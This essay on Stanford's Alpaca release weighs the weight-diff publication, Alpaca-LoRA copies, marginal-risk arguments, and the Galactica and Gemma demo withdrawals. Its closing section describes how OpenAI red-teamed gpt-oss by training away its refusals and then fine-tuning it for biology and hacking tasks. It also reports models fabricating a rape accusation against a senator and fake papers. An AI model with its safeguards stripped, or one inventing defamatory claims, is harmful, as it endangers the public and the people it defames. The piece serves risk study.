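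Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing the recipe would show everyone, including bad actors, that a model like Alpaca was feasible to build. They hoped this would also prompt "swift defensive action", especially from academics who could now do safety research on such a model. They thought the benefits to research outweighed the risks.

The Stanford researchers argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple. Releasing them would also let laboratories run controlled comparisons on the same material. The demo could itself spread harmful text more widely, and its safeguards would no longer apply once other people could run the model.

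The recipe probably revealed little that was secret. Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that the dataset was "just a combination of known ideas", and Kiela thought somebody was bound to be the first to fine-tune LLaMA on instructions. If Stanford hadn't published the recipe, another group might well have published something similar within weeks. But Stanford also showed that the combination worked. Taori and colleagues were "quite surprised" by how well Alpaca did against text-davinci-003, so the result was presumably news to some of the bad actors too.

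Whether the "minimal further risk" claim holds depends on who is using the material. Stanford's data saved anyone copying Alpaca the cost of generating examples, and finished weights would also save them the cost of training. An organised group of fraudsters would hardly notice the saving, but it could determine whether a curious person with one home computer used the model at all. The claim is also a little circular, because the extra risk was small only if Stanford published the recipe, which it chose to do.

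The promised research did follow, including two studies that a demo alone would not have allowed. Min and colleagues scored three sizes of Alpaca fact by fact, which depended on other people being able to build the model. Kaplan and colleagues were still using Stanford's examples to study hallucination in 2026.

### Publishing the weights without publishing LLaMA

At launch, the team intended to release Alpaca's weights too, but it wanted guidance from Meta first. Alpaca's weights are LLaMA's weights with adjustments, so posting them would have distributed a modified copy of a model that Meta licensed case by case. To avoid this, Stanford released a weight diff, a file containing only the adjustments.

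Suppose one of LLaMA's weights is 0.70 and fine-tuning moved it to 0.73. Stanford publishes the difference, or diff, of 0.03. Someone who has LLaMA can add 0.03 to 0.70 to get Alpaca's weight. Without LLaMA, they can't recover the weight, because a change from 0.10 to 0.13 would give the same difference. Stanford's script, mirrored on the code-hosting site GitVerse, does this subtraction for every weight in the model. To reverse it, a user follows the three steps in Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*: convert Meta's LLaMA weights to a standard format, download the diff, and run a recovery program.

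Featherless' *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) gives the diff's publication date as 13 April, a month after the launch.

| | At launch, 13 March | After the withdrawal, late March | After the diff, 13 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | Online | Offline | Offline |
| Data | Public | Public | Public |
| Code | Public | Public | Public, with a program for recovering the weights |
| Weights | Planned, pending guidance from Meta | Not released | Public as a diff, usable only with LLaMA 7B |

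Only people who had LLaMA's weights could rebuild Alpaca from the diff, so in principle Meta still controlled who could use it. But LLaMA had been on BitTorrent since early March, so in practice this requirement stopped only people who respected Meta's licence. Stanford's own licence for the diff, which ruled out commercial use, also stopped only people who respected it.

The timing is a little odd, because Stanford released the diff about three weeks after calling its content filters inadequate, and the diff had no filter. Taori and colleagues' original argument would explain the release, since they already considered the weights a minor addition to the recipe. But the demo had given the team new evidence about how Alpaca behaved in public, and Stanford does not seem to have explained whether that evidence affected its decision to release the weights.

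### Copies of Alpaca

By then, withholding the weights would have achieved very little. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had already started a replication called Alpaca-LoRA. The earliest file dates in Hack Liberty's *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), a mirror of the project, are from the afternoon of 13 March, the day Stanford announced Alpaca. On the evening of 14 March, while Stanford's demo was still running, Wang added a link to the first public alternative, a version that people could try on Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser.

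Wang's method needed much less hardware. In its README, Stanford estimated that ordinary fine-tuning of a model this size takes

7 × 4 × 4 = 112 gigabytes

of graphics memory. The model has seven billion weights, each takes four bytes, and training has to hold about four numbers for every weight, including the weight itself and the direction in which to change it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers, so most of the extra storage disappears and the total falls to about 7 × 4 = 28 gigabytes. Wang cut this further with software that stores the weights less precisely. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Alpaca-LoRA*, which reproduces the project's README, training took hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. The finished model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer that cost $55.

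Meta's approval process also mattered little by this point. Wang's example commands fetch LLaMA from a copy that a third party had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without involving Meta. Hugging Face also donated the processor time for a public Alpaca-LoRA demo, so Wang did not have to pay the kind of hosting costs Stanford had cited when it removed its own. The Stanford Daily found the Alpaca-LoRA demo running on 2 April, less than two weeks after the date the newspaper gave for the end of Stanford's demo.

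The copy, Alpaca-LoRA, also made things up. Wang asked three models about "the king of France in 2019". Alpaca-LoRA and Stanford's Alpaca both answered that the king was Emmanuel Macron, while text-davinci-003 first called the king's role "largely symbolic" and then stated that France is a republic. One question cannot establish an error rate, but closing the demo did not take Alpaca's false answers out of circulation.

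By 2 April, more than 17,500 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, Stanford's repository, and more than 2,400 had forked it, which means copying its files. Forking doesn't train a model, so The Stanford Daily exaggerated when it described each fork as a user's own iteration of the model. The related projects listed in Wang's README are better evidence of actual use. They include a program for running Alpaca on an ordinary processor, a chat interface, an effort to clean up Stanford's data, and versions trained on translations into six Iberian languages.

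Closing the demo ended the easiest access through Stanford for people who could use a web page but wouldn't run code. It also shut down the only version known to have had a content filter, a watermark and a team collecting reports of failures. Wang's README mentions none of these. A visitor who moved from Stanford's page to Wang's got much the same model with fewer safeguards, although Stanford had already found its own filter inadequate.

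### How much risk did Alpaca add?

Hashimoto did not expect Alpaca to change the competition between AI companies, because he saw the base model as the bottleneck. Yudkowsky was more alarmed, and argued on Twitter that a company offering broad access to its model, even for a fee, lets competitors make a near-copy without doing the same work. If the company managed to ban commercial imitations, he expected copies to appear on BitTorrent instead.

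Yudkowsky and Hashimoto agree that an imitator needs a strong base model first, since Yudkowsky was describing a competitor that already has one and lacks only the training that makes it useful. They differ on how much of a closed model's value the imitator gets. Gudibande and colleagues' experiments support Hashimoto on this point, because their imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. But the LLaMA leak had already eased the base-model bottleneck Hashimoto described for anyone content with a model of that quality.

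Kiela told The Stanford Daily that one of the safest ways forward was to make sure the technology "is not in too few hands". Alpaca helped only partly with this, because it put fine-tuning within reach of students and hobbyists but left them dependent on Meta for LLaMA. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's next series, Llama 2, would cost around $6 million in rented processor time. They expected open models to increase competition among the businesses that build on them, but not among chipmakers.

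Kapoor and colleagues also proposed settling arguments about misuse by assessing marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily new defences could address the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties.

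Disinformation is a fair test case because Taori and colleagues had named it as a danger. A person or small group might have used Alpaca to mass-produce false news stories, but they could already do that with OpenAI's models. OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens for GPT-3, so a thousand stories of about 750 words would have cost roughly $20. Among the existing defences, OpenAI could close the group's account and social media companies could remove the posts.

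Alpaca got around only the first of those defences. Someone running it at home has no account to lose, and nobody sees what they ask for. The stories would be no better than text-davinci-003's, and the group would still have to get people to read them. New defences aimed at the text, such as watermarking, would have been difficult because a home user could leave out the watermark. On this reasoning, Alpaca's marginal risk was mainly a loss of oversight, and it was probably small. This is a judgement about plausibility, because Stanford published no measurements of how persuasive Alpaca's disinformation was or whether anyone used it.

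The wider research also had gaps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The study on disinformation lacked both an account of existing defences and evidence of marginal risk. They added that such gaps do not make a study wrong. Their method does not always favour release, since they also found that image models with open weights had considerably increased the risk of fake sexual pictures of real people.

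The test's 25 authors include Percy Liang, one of Alpaca's three faculty members, and Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta. Several of them had released open models themselves, though that is no reason to reject the test.

Stanford also used a different baseline from the one in this test. Taori and colleagues judged the data and weights against a world in which the recipe was already public. Kapoor and colleagues would judge the whole release against the world before it, which is a harder standard to meet. Alpaca might still have passed, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that passing would not settle whether to release a model, because their method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

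### Galactica and Gemma

Four months before Stanford closed its demo, Meta withdrew the demo of its science model, Galactica, but kept the model available. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported that academics had found Galactica attributing nonexistent papers to real authors. Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automated filters. Meta announced that it had "paused" the demo and that researchers could still get the models. A page on the software index PyPI still directs users to all of Galactica's weights.

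Unlike Stanford, Meta eventually cited its model's false answers as a reason for removing a demo, that of Galactica. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Pineau said the company took it down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". She said the public had expected a finished product, when Meta had offered a research project. When people asked why they had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, Meta's next release, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the abuse that Meta had received over Galactica. The leak soon let people get LLaMA without the form.

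Google had a similar problem with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, in autumn 2025. Someone asked Gemma whether Senator Marsha Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. No such accusation exists, but the model produced one, along with links to fake news stories. Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator* (2025) pointed out that the model placed the events in a 1987 election campaign, eleven years before Blackburn first ran for the state senate.

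Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try its models. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, the company said that AI Studio was for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which it had never intended. Developers could still send Gemma questions through Google's programming interface, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* reports that they could also still download the models.

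In a letter published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She was right, and Kapoor and colleagues had already made the general point that a developer can stop further downloads from its own channels but cannot revoke the copies people already have. Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down completely until it could control them, but for the same reason Google could not have done so, at least for Gemma.

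Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not make up an accusation when asked the same question, and took this as proof that the harm was avoidable. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests Google could do better in a product it hosted and maintained. Companies also have a legal reason to care most about the versions they host. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed a defamation suit over Google's earlier chatbot Bard to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

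Removing a public page made people less likely to mistake Meta's or Google's research model for a reference work, and it stopped the company from serving false answers there. Closing the demo protected Stanford in the same way, whatever its reasons. Unlike the two companies, Stanford had not yet released its model's weights when it closed the demo. It could still have withheld them, but that would have achieved almost nothing because Wang's copy already existed.

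### Testing what an attacker could do

Stanford planned to do much of its safety research on Alpaca after the release. Taori and colleagues' future plans included auditing and automated red teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. By contrast, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models for misuse before releasing their weights in August 2025.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

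In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of processor time, more than 1,600 times what Alpaca cost. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. (Alpaca had no safety training to remove.) They then gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and separately trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

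The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". The hacking version scored below o3, and no model broke into the simulated computer networks without hints. Other open models already matched or nearly matched the unmodified gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added only a small risk.

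These results call for caution, partly because OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release, though it did seek outside feedback. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also acknowledged that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. They tested only for biological and cyber threats, not for the disinformation that worried Stanford. They mentioned hallucination only as something that might make one of two models with the same scores more dangerous.

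It would be unfair to expect this from Stanford in 2023, since Alpaca was a far weaker model and a university team did not have a million dollars to spend on attacking it. But the team could have afforded a smaller test. It could have asked Alpaca and text-davinci-003 for the same hundred pieces of disinformation and had strangers compare the results, which would have provided some evidence for its claim about risk.

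Wallace and colleagues also identified a problem with relying on marginal risk. If every developer compares its model only with the open models already available, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any single one adding much. Stanford's reasoning has the same weakness. LLaMA's leak reduced the risk that Alpaca added, and Alpaca did the same for Alpaca-LoRA. The total risk was probably still tolerable because these models made basic errors, such as saying that France had a king. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach "High".
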